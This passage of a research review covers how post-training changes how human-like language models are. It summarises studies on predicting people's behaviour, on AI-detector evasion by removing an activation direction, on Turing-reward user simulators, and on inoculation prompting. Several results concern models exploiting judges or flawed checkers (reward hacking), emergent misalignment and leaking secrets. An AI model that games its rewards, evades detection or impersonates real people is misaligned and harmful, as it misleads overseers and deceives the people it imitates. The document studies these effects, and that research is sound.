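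The recognition questions suggest that the original training lacked pressure to use the context. They present the same two options with different descriptions, so the correct answer changes with the context, and a model that ignores the context cannot do well. Objective conditioning creates the same pressure when the reward depends on the condition. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether conditioned training would have prevented the loss.

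They did propose a way to keep the default itself from narrowing. A developer chooses a target distribution q over perspectives, and training adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from it. If p_RLHF(s) is how often ordinary RLHF would express perspective s at its optimum, the new optimum is

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a)·q(s)^a, where a = λ/(λ + β)

For example, suppose a model trained with RLHF would express one of two perspectives 99% of the time, and the target is an even split. Setting λ equal to β gives a split of about 91% to 9%, and setting it to nine times β gives about 61% to 39%. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the responses stay the same as under RLHF.

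In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of this method moved the model's default on one value dimension closer to its target while a reward pushed the model towards one side of a different dimension. The method controls how often each view appears when the user states no preference. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether it also preserves the model's ability to follow stated preferences.

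## Does standard post-training make responses less human-like?

Post-training usually makes responses less human-like on the measures recent studies have used. It includes everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Post-trained models predict people's behaviour slightly less well, and software can detect their writing far more easily. However, in an older study, human feedback made GPT-3 more human-like on language tasks, and no study has cleanly separated the effects of each training stage.

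### Three measures of human-likeness

Researchers have measured human-likeness in three main ways:

- how much probability a model gives to what people actually did in an experiment
- how closely its text matches human text in wording or style
- how often a judge, either a person or a program, takes its text for a person's

Post-training can make a model worse at predicting people's choices without making any single answer look less human. Suppose 60% of people prefer a guaranteed £5 to a gamble, and a base model (one with only pretraining) also picks the £5 60% of the time. If raters slightly favour that answer, so that its reward is 0.1 higher, RLHF at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of picking the £5 by about 2.7. The trained model then picks it 80% of the time. Its average negative log-likelihood on people's choices, a standard measure of prediction error, rises from 0.67 to 0.78. But people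 make both choices, so a judge who saw a single answer would have no reason to suspect a machine.

Conversely, a model that learned to add slang and typing errors might convince more judges that it is human without predicting anyone's choices better. A model that recited a newspaper article would match human text perfectly but would not converse like a person.

### Predicting what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues used the first measure in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response.

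In one experiment, participants pressed E if a compound word existed in English and R if it didn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but incorrectly pressed R for "seaplane". To predict this person's responses well, a model has to give some probability to the mistake.

The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the change in prediction error divided by its standard deviation. Prediction got worse by an average of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every pair, regardless of model size.

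For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones did.

Post-training may make models too sure of the most common answer, as in the £5 example, but that can't be the whole reason their responses become less human-like. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change a model's top choice, so that choice would match people's responses as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also matched people's responses less often.

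Rewarding correct answers could cause this second kind of loss. Suppose 70% of people give an intuitive but wrong answer to a puzzle, and the correct answer earns 0.2 more reward. At β = 0.1, a model that initially matched these proportions would give the correct answer 76% of the time after training. Its most likely answer would then match 30% of people instead of 70%. This fits the finding that reasoning was one of the two task types with the largest losses. The other was psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language.

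Binz and colleagues also tried persona prompts, which come before the transcript and give details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis in the form of an interview. They made almost no difference for base or instruction-tuned models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The transcripts may already have contained much of the useful information, because they included the person's earlier responses. Personas could still help a model reproduce a group's average, which this test didn't measure.

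The test format probably favoured base models, because pretraining teaches models to continue documents. But the loss isn't inevitable, since a model fine-tuned on people's responses predicted the results of new experiments better than it had before.

### Writing like a person

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how the original author, a base model, and the post-trained version of that model continued the same human-written openings. The openings came from five kinds of text, and the researchers kept only model continuations within 20% of the length of the human one.

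The first probe measured overlap with a reference corpus of about 600 billion tokens, mostly from before 2023. For each word in a continuation, a program found the longest run of words starting at that word that appeared verbatim in the corpus. The table gives the average length of these runs.

| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
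| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order was the same in every row, but most of the drop in each from human to post-trained text came between human and base-model text. The corpus contains some of the sources of the human texts, such as the website that supplied the college essays, so exact copies may have raised the human scores. Base models may also have scored higher by reproducing passages from their training data. Lower overlap could therefore reflect less copying as well as less human-like writing.

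The second probe used AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the researchers' tests, flagged 98.5% of post-trained continuations and 9.2% of base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. These differences are much larger than those Binz and colleagues found in behaviour.

However, a detector's results depend on its training data. Commercial detectors were probably trained mainly on the output of chat models, so they may miss a base model's text simply because it differs from that output. The base models' text was also much worse. A language model acting as judge rated the post-trained version better in about 94% of comparisons on fluency and 97% on relevance, counting each tie as half a win.

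Part of the difference also came from the prompts. The base models continued plain text, while the post-trained models received a chat instruction to begin with the same words. When the researchers gave both versions plain text, post-training still raised detection rates by 51 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B.

### Removing the style

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the network. At each layer, they averaged a model's internal activity as it wrote and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. This gave a direction v, scaled to length 1. While the post-trained model wrote, they removed the part of its activity x that lay along this direction:

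x′ = x − (x·v)v

They chose the layer that lowered Pangram's detection rate most on 25 prompts, then tested it on 500 other prompts. The table shows six of the 11 models. Binoculars is another detector, which they did not use to choose the layer.

| Model | Flagged by Pangram before | After | Change with Binoculars, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 2.0% | −20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2% | 2.6% | −58.8 |
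| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 26.6% | −26.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 62.6% | −42.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99.0% | 93.0% | +8.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 95.6% | 89.8% | +12.2 |

Removing a single direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points for seven models and by less than 10 points for three. Removing random directions, tested on four models, lowered it by at most 1.6 points. So in most of these models, much of what Pangram detects depends on a single direction.

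Removing the same direction also removes some of the quality that post-training added. Fluency and relevance each fell by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale, though the text remained better than the base models'. In an essay on Chinese values, the edited model wrote "the way we get these things, that's change". The quality test included the Tulu and OLMo models, whose detection rates hardly changed, so quality may drop more in the models where the method works.

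### Do training objectives matter more than scale?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training is not the cause of language models' style. The study compared how often 24 features, such as lists, semicolons and stock phrases, appeared in 1,000 responses from each of 13 models and in large collections of human text. On average, the models used "delve into" about 37 times as often as human text did, and semicolons only 3% as often.

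Four of the base models had an instruction-tuned counterpart. The table gives the average ratio of model frequency to human frequency, where 1 means a match.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but Mahapatra's conclusion that post-training does not make the style worse is too strong. The ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and a few extreme features dominate the averages, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Headers alone account for over four-fifths of the total for the instruction-tuned OLMo model, because its comparison text contained almost no headers.

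Mahapatra attributes the excess to the prompts, which all ask for essays and analysis, whereas the human collections contain many kinds of document. People answering the same prompts would probably also use lists and "in conclusion" more often than the average web page does. Once a model has started a list, it also tends to continue it. This probably explains part of the excess. But Anand and colleagues compared continuations of the same openings, which largely removes differences in genre, and they still found a shift after post-training.

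Model size didn't predict how far a model's style departed from human text, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. To test the training objective, Mahapatra trained four models of 410 million parameters from scratch. Three were trained with a bonus for spreading probability over more possible next tokens.

| Weight of the bonus | Average ratio to human frequency | Perplexity (lower means better prediction of text) |
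|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 |

Mahapatra recommends a weight of 5 because it gave the most varied text. However, the weight of 0.1 came closest to the human frequencies, and a perplexity of 787 means the model had become very bad at predicting ordinary text. An average near 1 can also hide large errors, since a feature that appears twice as often as it should cancels out one that never appears. The experiment shows that the pretraining objective can change a small model's style, but it doesn't test what preference training does.

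### Why did human feedback make GPT-3 more human-like?

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF on tasks covering subject–verb agreement, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of events. The RLHF version gave significantly more human-like answers and made more human-like errors. Its uncertainty also closely tracked how much people disagreed with one another.

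The same team reports preliminary figures for the agreement task in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025). Given "The dog with the cats is/are", people sometimes choose "are" because a plural noun comes just before the verb. On sentences of this type, the original GPT-3 was right 97% of the time and the RLHF version 28%. Across nine sentence types, model accuracy correlated with human accuracy at −0.04 for the original and 0.86 for the RLHF version. The team suggests that annotators may have unconsciously preferred responses with such errors, but it did not test this.

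Binz and colleagues may have found the opposite because they used a different measure. The subject matter can't explain the difference, because psycholinguistic tasks were among those where post-training did the most damage. A correlation shows whether a model makes more errors on the sentences where people make more errors, but ignores how often it gets them right. Suppose people choose the right verb 80% of the time in sentences like the one about the dog. If the two accuracies above were the probabilities each model gave the right verb, the original GPT-3 would have a prediction error of 0.73 and the RLHF version 1.08. The RLHF version would then predict people's choices less well on these sentences, despite its higher correlation across all nine types.

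The prompts also differed. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues gave the models instructions and one sentence at a time, without examples. This format suits a model trained to follow instructions, but the original GPT-3 may not have fully understood the task. The transcripts in Psych-201 include earlier responses, so a base model can infer the task from them.

The age of the models may matter too. The GPT-3 versions date from 2022 or earlier, and the gap that Binz and colleagues measured was close to zero in Qwen2 and grew in later generations. Early RLHF may have made responses more human-like, and later post-training may have made them less so as developers put more weight on correct reasoning. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so the effects of measure, prompt and model generation can't yet be separated.

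### Which stage is responsible?

The designs differ in which stages they can blame.

| Study | Comparison | Possible causes of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | Base and post-trained models, both given plain transcripts | Any post-training stage, but not the chat format |
| Anand and colleagues, main test | Base models given plain text, post-trained models given chat instructions | Any post-training stage, or the chat format |
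| Anand and colleagues, control | Three pairs of models, all given plain text | Any post-training stage, but not the chat format |
| Mahapatra | Four base and instruction-tuned pairs | Too uncertain to assign a cause |
| Contreras Kallens and colleagues | Three versions of GPT-3 | Instruction tuning, RLHF or other changes between versions |

The chat format contributes to the worse predictions but doesn't fully explain them. When Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into each model's usual chat template, predictions got even worse, especially for Qwen3.

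The effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training are harder to separate. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues attribute the change in GPT-3 to RLHF, but the difference from the original model also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which comes first in OpenAI's recipe as described by Askell, Welinder and colleagues. The instruction-tuned version in the 2024 study helps narrow down the cause, provided that the versions didn't differ in other ways. Preference training can also make responses more or less human-like depending on its data. For example, *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO with conversational data made responses more natural.

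Anand and colleagues studied the stages more directly, using two model families whose developers released a version after each stage. In the Tulu family, removing the style direction from the supervised fine-tuned version lowered Pangram's detection rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the kind of text. The drop was at most 12 points for the DPO version and at most 28 for the final reinforcement learning version. The researchers infer that supervised fine-tuning introduces the most stable part of the style.

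But these figures show how much of the style the method could remove after each stage, which may differ from how much the stage added. The style could be just as strong after DPO but no longer lie along a single direction. The OLMo results also don't fit the inference, because after supervised fine-tuning the same edit made Pangram flag more text in four of the five categories. Identifying which stage adds the style would take training runs that start from the same base model and change one stage at a time.

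## Can conditioning make responses more human-like?

Training can make responses more human-like, but in the studies that measured this, most of the improvement came from changing the reward. Extra context during training also seems to help. One reinforcement learning study below kept its reward and removed some of the information the model gets about the person it imitates, which had little effect on human-likeness. None of the studies removed all of this information, so the full effect of conditioning on it is still unknown.

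These studies were also meant for different uses. Some trained user simulators, models that play the person talking to an assistant so that developers can test the assistant without recruiting people. A good simulator may need to ask vague questions and make typing errors, which would be faults in an assistant.

### Control settings in early chatbots

The oldest evidence comes from supervised training, without a reward. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) controlled four properties of a small chatbot's replies: repetition, specificity (how rare the words were), relatedness to the other person's last message, and how often the chatbot asked questions. The chatbot was an LSTM, an older type of network than the one behind current language models.

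They used two methods of control. Conditional training is the tagging procedure described earlier, with labels for a reply's properties instead of its quality. Weighted decoding leaves the training alone and changes the score of each possible next word during generation:

score(word) = log π(word | x, earlier words) + w·f(word)

Here f measures a feature of the word, such as how rare it is, and w sets how much that feature counts. For example, giving a negative weight to repeated word pairs makes the model repeat itself less.

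The question setting applied to a whole conversation. At setting 7, the model trained on examples in which 70% of the replies contained a question mark, so it learned to include questions at about that rate and to place them where they fit. Across the eleven settings, the share of replies with a question ranged from 1.4% to 97.7%.

Conditional training failed to control repetition because the data contained too few repetitive replies to learn from. It also failed to control relatedness; changing the setting had little effect on the replies. See and colleagues concluded that the model could learn simple properties of a reply but not how the reply relates to the message before it. Weighted decoding could control both repetition and relatedness, although extreme weights produced nonsense.

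Crowdworkers then chatted with one of 28 versions for six turns and rated it on eight qualities. More than 100 people rated each version. The humanness scale ran from 1 ("Definitely a bot") to 4 ("Definitely a human"), and engagingness measured how much people enjoyed the chat. The table shows four of the eight ratings, corrected for strict and lenient raters. All are out of 4 except avoiding repetition, which is out of 3.

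| Version | Avoiding repetition | Interestingness | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Repetition and specificity, by weighted decoding | 2.84 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Repetition control, with questions by conditional training | 2.81 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Stricter repetition control | 2.87 | 2.88 | 2.97 | 2.62 |
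| Another person | 2.79 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition had by far the largest effect on humanness. The stricter version, which also stopped the chatbot from copying word pairs from its partner or repeating them within a reply, had the highest humanness score of all 28 versions. Adding the question setting raised engagingness by 0.17 and lowered humanness by 0.05, but each score had an uncertainty of about 0.1, so neither change is clear. In direct comparisons, people found the more specific version in the table more interesting 75.5% of the time. Controlling relatedness didn't improve the ratings, and strong settings lowered them.

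The most engaging version asked a question in 66% of its replies, compared with 29% for the people in the dataset. Less engaging versions asked questions at a rate closer to the human one.

### Rewarding a match to a particular person

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write what a particular person might say next. Their method, Turing-RL, conditions the model on two to six of that person's past conversations or discussion threads, and on a short persona that another language model wrote from the same history. The persona covers the person's preferences, verbal habits, usual message length and background.

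The reward comes from a test of whether the response could pass for the person's own. A judge model reads the person's history and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6

A generated reply that the judge can't tell from the real one scores 4 and earns a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because the model had exploited the judge in early trials, and a reply that seems far more human than a real person's probably exploits the judge too.

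The judge's input includes the history, so the reward depends on the condition, as in other forms of objective conditioning. A reply that suits one user can score badly for another.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B with conversations from Reddit and from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and AI assistants. The model first trained to imitate real replies, with reasoning added by another copy of Qwen3-8B. It then trained with GRPO on the Turing reward and a penalty for replies much longer or shorter than the real one.

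Two baselines started from the same imitation model and received the same histories and personas, but used different rewards. Sim-RL rewarded replies for matching the content of the real reply. Logprob-RL rewarded reasoning that made the real reply more probable.

Turing-RL scored highest for human-likeness in both domains, with a wide lead on chat, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. GPT-5 did little better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model because its replies tended to be long, cautious and typical of an assistant. Turing-RL also matched the content of the real replies about as well as Sim-RL, which was trained to match it.

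The results from human judges were less clear. Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people, who read a user's history and chose which of two replies came from that user. The table shows how often they chose the generated reply. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Sim-RL | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

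On chat, Turing-RL beat both imitation and Sim-RL by a statistically significant margin. On Reddit, it beat imitation but not Sim-RL. The Reddit test was harder for the participants, who took about 48% longer per word.

If people couldn't tell generated replies from real ones, they would choose the generated ones 50% of the time. At 57% on chat, Turing-RL's replies seemed more typical of the user than what the user had actually written. Real people sometimes do unexpected things. In one chat example, the user abruptly changed the subject, while every model continued with the previous topic. A model that always wrote the most plausible reply could win many of these comparisons and still miss much of the variety in how people talk.

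Sonnet generally picked out the real reply more accurately than the human participants did, so they missed some detectable differences. The 49% for imitation therefore doesn't show that imitation had already solved the problem.

Some of what the model learned carried over to a new setting, conversations in which users ask an assistant to complete tasks. Sonnet's average score there rose from 3.27 after imitation to 3.65 for Sim-RL and 3.86 for Turing-RL. All three are below 4, so the real replies still seemed more human on average.

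### Using feedback to write a better attempt

A user simulator can fail for reasons that a score doesn't explain, such as being too polite or giving in too quickly. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, therefore let the model read a critique during training. Their model, DITTO, learns as follows:

1. The model writes a draft response to the prompt.
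2. A judge gives the draft a score and a written critique.
3. The model reads the critique and writes a second response, which the judge also scores.
4. GRPO compares all the drafts and second responses to the same prompt, and trains the model to produce the better ones without the critique.

Suppose two drafts score 0.3 and 0.4, and the second responses score 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, so the drafts get advantages of about −1.3 and −0.6, and the second responses get about +0.6 and +1.3. Training makes the second responses more likely when the model sees only the prompt. A separate GRPO term trains the model to use the critiques better.

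In one exercise, the model played a seller who needed at least $17.30 from a buyer. Early in training, according to the critique, the seller was dismissive and never offered a deal that could reach that price. After 100 steps, the seller was proposing bonuses and credit arrangements, which were, according to the critique, too complicated for a buyer who wanted a simple cash sale.

DITTO started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sun and colleagues compared DITTO with ordinary GRPO on ten tasks, using the same training data and general set-up. The table shows the five tasks most relevant to human-likeness.

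| Task | What the model has to do | Before training | GRPO | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLLM | Write a user's message to an assistant | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| MirrorBench | Write all of a user's messages in a conversation | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| TwinVoice | Choose the reply that fits a person's history | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 |
| CoSER | Play characters from novels | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 |
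| Mistakes | Choose the wrong answer that a student's misconception would produce | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 |
| Average of all ten tasks | | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 |

Ordinary GRPO produced about three-quarters of the average improvement, and the critiques accounted for the rest. DITTO beat GRPO on eight tasks, but the researchers tested only 100 examples per task, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. On FanToM, a test of who knows what in a conversation, the two methods scored 0.95 and 0.94. DITTO also generates a second response for every draft, so a comparison at equal compute would give GRPO twice as many drafts.

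A model can score a high average without behaving more like a human. Three of the ten tasks test whether a model can work out what characters believe, including what they believe about other people's beliefs. People make mistakes on such questions, so a model that answers them all correctly would be less like a person. On the task that required reproducing students' mistakes, the critiques didn't help.

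The evaluation relied on automatic measures, including language-model judges, and GPT-5-nano judged most of the tasks in both training and testing. GPT-5-nano also wrote the critiques used to train DITTO. DITTO outscored it on nine of the ten tasks, so DITTO did more than copy GPT-5-nano, but it could still have learned to produce responses that GPT-5-nano scores highly.

Sun and colleagues also tried variants of SDPO, the self-distillation method that uses feedback to correct individual tokens. On Sotopia, a set of social role-plays that includes the sale to Samuel, SDPO alone collapsed on most measures. Combining it with GRPO helped but still did worse than DITTO. SDPO's success on programming problems may therefore not carry over to social behaviour, where the feedback is more subjective.

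### Changing only the reward

A developer can also train for human-likeness without adding context. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) did this with a score built from traits that separate people from chatbots. They started with 557 games from a Turing test, in which someone talked to a person and an AI and then guessed which was which. GPT-5 made its own guesses and explained them, and the researchers condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 traits.

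GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a logistic regression learned a weight for each trait. The 16 traits with the largest weights made up the final score, which identified the human side with 77% accuracy. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight, at +1.37, followed by small typing errors and informal grammar, at +0.71.

Treating such a score as a definition of human-likeness is risky, because a model can raise its score by phrasing things less naturally. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, and asking natural follow-up questions had a weight of −0.43. The AIs in those games may have overdone both, or the traits may overlap with others in the regression.

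Hasan and colleagues generated conversations in which models played patients talking to a doctor, scored them, and used DPO to train seven models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. In a test where 69 people played the doctor, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8% for seeming more human, compared with 53.6% for the untrained version and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

Each of these rates combines results against both of the other models. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which estimate how often one model would beat another. Based on these ratings, the trained model would beat the untrained one only about 55% of the time. The totals show that people compared those two directly 108 times, which is too few to distinguish 55% from 50%.

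Training barely changed the larger models' scores on two tests of emotional intelligence, and some of the smaller models improved. But the 14-billion-parameter model's responses became less varied in several traits, including brevity and follow-up questions. This makes sense because the score has no target, so it rewards a model for being brief every time, even though people are brief only some of the time.

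Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoided a fixed list of traits by training a second model, the discriminator, to tell human work from the model's. Their method, VARL, also uses a checker that decides whether each output is acceptable. The reward is

r = correct × D

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the output. An incorrect answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

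The discriminator keeps training alongside the model, so the reward for a feature depends on how often the model uses it. For a feature that appears with frequency h in human work and m in the model's, an ideal discriminator gives D = h/(h + m). If 10% of human stories end with a twist but 40% of the model's do, a twist scores 0.2. If only 5% of the model's stories ended with a twist, it would score 0.67. Lower scores for overused features push the model to match how often people use a feature instead of using it as much as possible.

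Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks, with ordinary reinforcement learning from the checker alone as the main baseline.

| Task | Result with VARL | Result with the checker alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits like those people made | Similar accuracy, but the model often rewrote the whole program |
| Writing stories | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with more variety | Win rate rose, but variety fell |
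| Solving number problems with a flawed checker | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little cheating | The model learned to exploit the checker |

Neither part of the reward was enough by itself. In bug fixing, a model trained only on the discriminator's reward made small, human-like edits but didn't become more accurate. A model trained only on the checker's reward became accurate but didn't pick up the human style, even though the prompt told it not to rewrite programs from scratch.

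These results show human-likeness only in the features the researchers measured. For code, the feature was the number of tokens changed. For stories, GPT-5.5 labelled 15 features such as tone, pacing and genre, and also judged which story was better. It still chose the human story 78% of the time.

### What does the condition add?

The studies changed different parts of the training, so only some of their comparisons say anything about conditioning.

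| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | Repetition control, no reward | Added a question setting | Humanness 2.40 to 2.35 |
| Wang and colleagues, main test | History and persona | Turing reward in place of similarity reward | Chosen by people 50% to 57% on chat, 52% to 50% on Reddit |
| Wang and colleagues, inputs | Turing reward | History, persona or both | Little change in human-likeness |
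| Sun and colleagues | Data and general set-up | Added critiques during training | Average score 0.678 to 0.726 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Persona in the prompt | Added training on the trait score | Overall win rate 53.6% to 61.8% |

DITTO comes closest to the missing test, and its result favours conditioning. But the critiques contain information that GRPO's scores leave out, so the gain could come from better feedback rather than from conditioning. DITTO also provides the critiques only during training, so it can't show what a model gains from knowing whom it is imitating.

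Turing-RL supplies that knowledge through the user's history and a persona that summarizes it, but Wang and colleagues never removed both at once. The model's responses were about as human-like with either one alone as with both, probably because the two overlap. In the chat data, the current conversation also often contains earlier messages from the same person, so the model could pick up some of their style even without a history. On Reddit, replies were more specific to the user and the discussion when the model had the full history.

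In principle, a user's history should matter most when the judge knows which user the model is supposed to imitate. Suppose 60% of users write in lowercase and 40% use capitals, and a reply earns 1 if it matches the user's habit and 0 otherwise. Without the history, a model that mixed the styles in those proportions would earn 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, and one that always wrote in lowercase would earn 0.6. With a history that showed the user's habit, the model could earn 1.

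In this example, the history improves the match to each person and preserves variety, because the model no longer gains by giving everyone the majority style. But if the judge didn't know the user and accepted either style as human, all three models would score the same. A condition may therefore do little to make responses more human-like in general, but help much more with imitating particular people.

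A direct test would train Turing-RL without giving the model a history or persona, while still showing the judge the history. Comparing this version with the original on users with unusual styles would show how much the model gains from seeing them.

### Costs and user preferences

A model that can imitate a particular person from a few conversations can also impersonate them. Wang and colleagues warn that such models could fabricate messages from real people or help with fraud, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors. But their reward trains the model to produce text that a judge can't tell from a person's, which works against detection.

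Training a model to behave more like a person in social situations can weaken safeguards. In the Sotopia role-plays, ordinary GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets, because gains on other goals could make up for a leak in the single combined score. Training with DITTO protected secrets better, since a critique could identify a leak directly.

It is also unclear whether people want human-like assistants. Turing-RL and HAL tested which response seemed more human, not which one people preferred. See and colleagues asked people about both enjoyment and humanness. Their most engaging chatbot scored 2.99 for enjoyment, almost level with the 3.04 for real people, but only 2.35 for humanness, against 3.35 for real people. They concluded that a chatbot doesn't have to be human-like to be enjoyable.

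That study used a small model from 2019, and its participants were making conversation rather than asking for help. Someone who wants a contract explained may care even less whether the explanation sounds human, but someone practising a difficult conversation may care a great deal. HAL's score rewards traits such as typing errors and ending a chat impatiently, which could make a simulated patient more convincing but would probably annoy most people using an assistant.

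## What happens when the training context is removed at deployment?

When the operator removes a training context, the behaviour learned with it may stay or largely disappear. The model keeps the behaviour if an instruction shaped the training responses but was left out of the training prompts. If the prompts included the instruction, the behaviour tends to weaken without it. Developers use this weakening to suppress unwanted traits, which often works under ordinary prompts, but the traits can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. The method can also weaken traits that developers want to keep.

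| Method | Instruction while writing the responses | Instruction in the training prompt | Aim under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Asks for the behaviour | None | Keep the behaviour |
| Inoculation prompting on a fixed dataset | Varies, since the data already exist | Asks for the unwanted trait | Lose the trait and keep the rest |
| Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | Permits the misbehaviour | The same instruction | Lose the trait and keep the rest |
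| Recontextualization | Discourages the misbehaviour, or is neutral | More permissive | Resist the misbehaviour |

### Keeping a behaviour without its instruction

Suppose a company puts a page of guidance on tone in front of every customer's question. The model has to process that page each time, which uses compute and takes up space in its input. With context distillation, a developer collects the model's responses with the page in its prompt, then trains the model to give the same responses without it. Context distillation is meant to change the model's default behaviour, whereas tagging good and bad text in pretraining leaves it largely unchanged.

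*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the loss, which for an instruction c is

E[KL(π_ref(y|x,c)‖π(y|x))]

The average runs over prompts x. The loss is zero when the new model without the instruction matches the old model with it.

Training directly on the page of guidance would have a different effect from context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early source of the method, illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas fine-tuning on the list would make the model more likely to write similar lists. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes that several groups independently discovered variants of context distillation.

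A newer version of context distillation trains the model on responses it writes without the context, much as self-distillation from feedback does. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on a maths test before training, or 77.6% with helpful knowledge in its prompt. Without that knowledge in the prompt, it scored 78.5% after ordinary context distillation and 79.7% after the newer version. Ordinary distillation's lead over prompting is within the margin of error, but the trained model clearly no longer needed the context.

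### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the prompt only during training and leaves the training responses unchanged. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, and both tested it with supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions without that instruction, but often still used capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead reversed this pattern. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

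They also trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Without inoculation, it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the inoculation instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

A more practical test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Training with a single instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour, so the one trained on insecure code kept writing it.

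Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, paid more attention to whether the model still learned useful skills. The last column of the table is the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training and how well it suppressed the trait afterwards.

| Task and model | Wanted skill | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
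| Coding, Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | Writing correct Python | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
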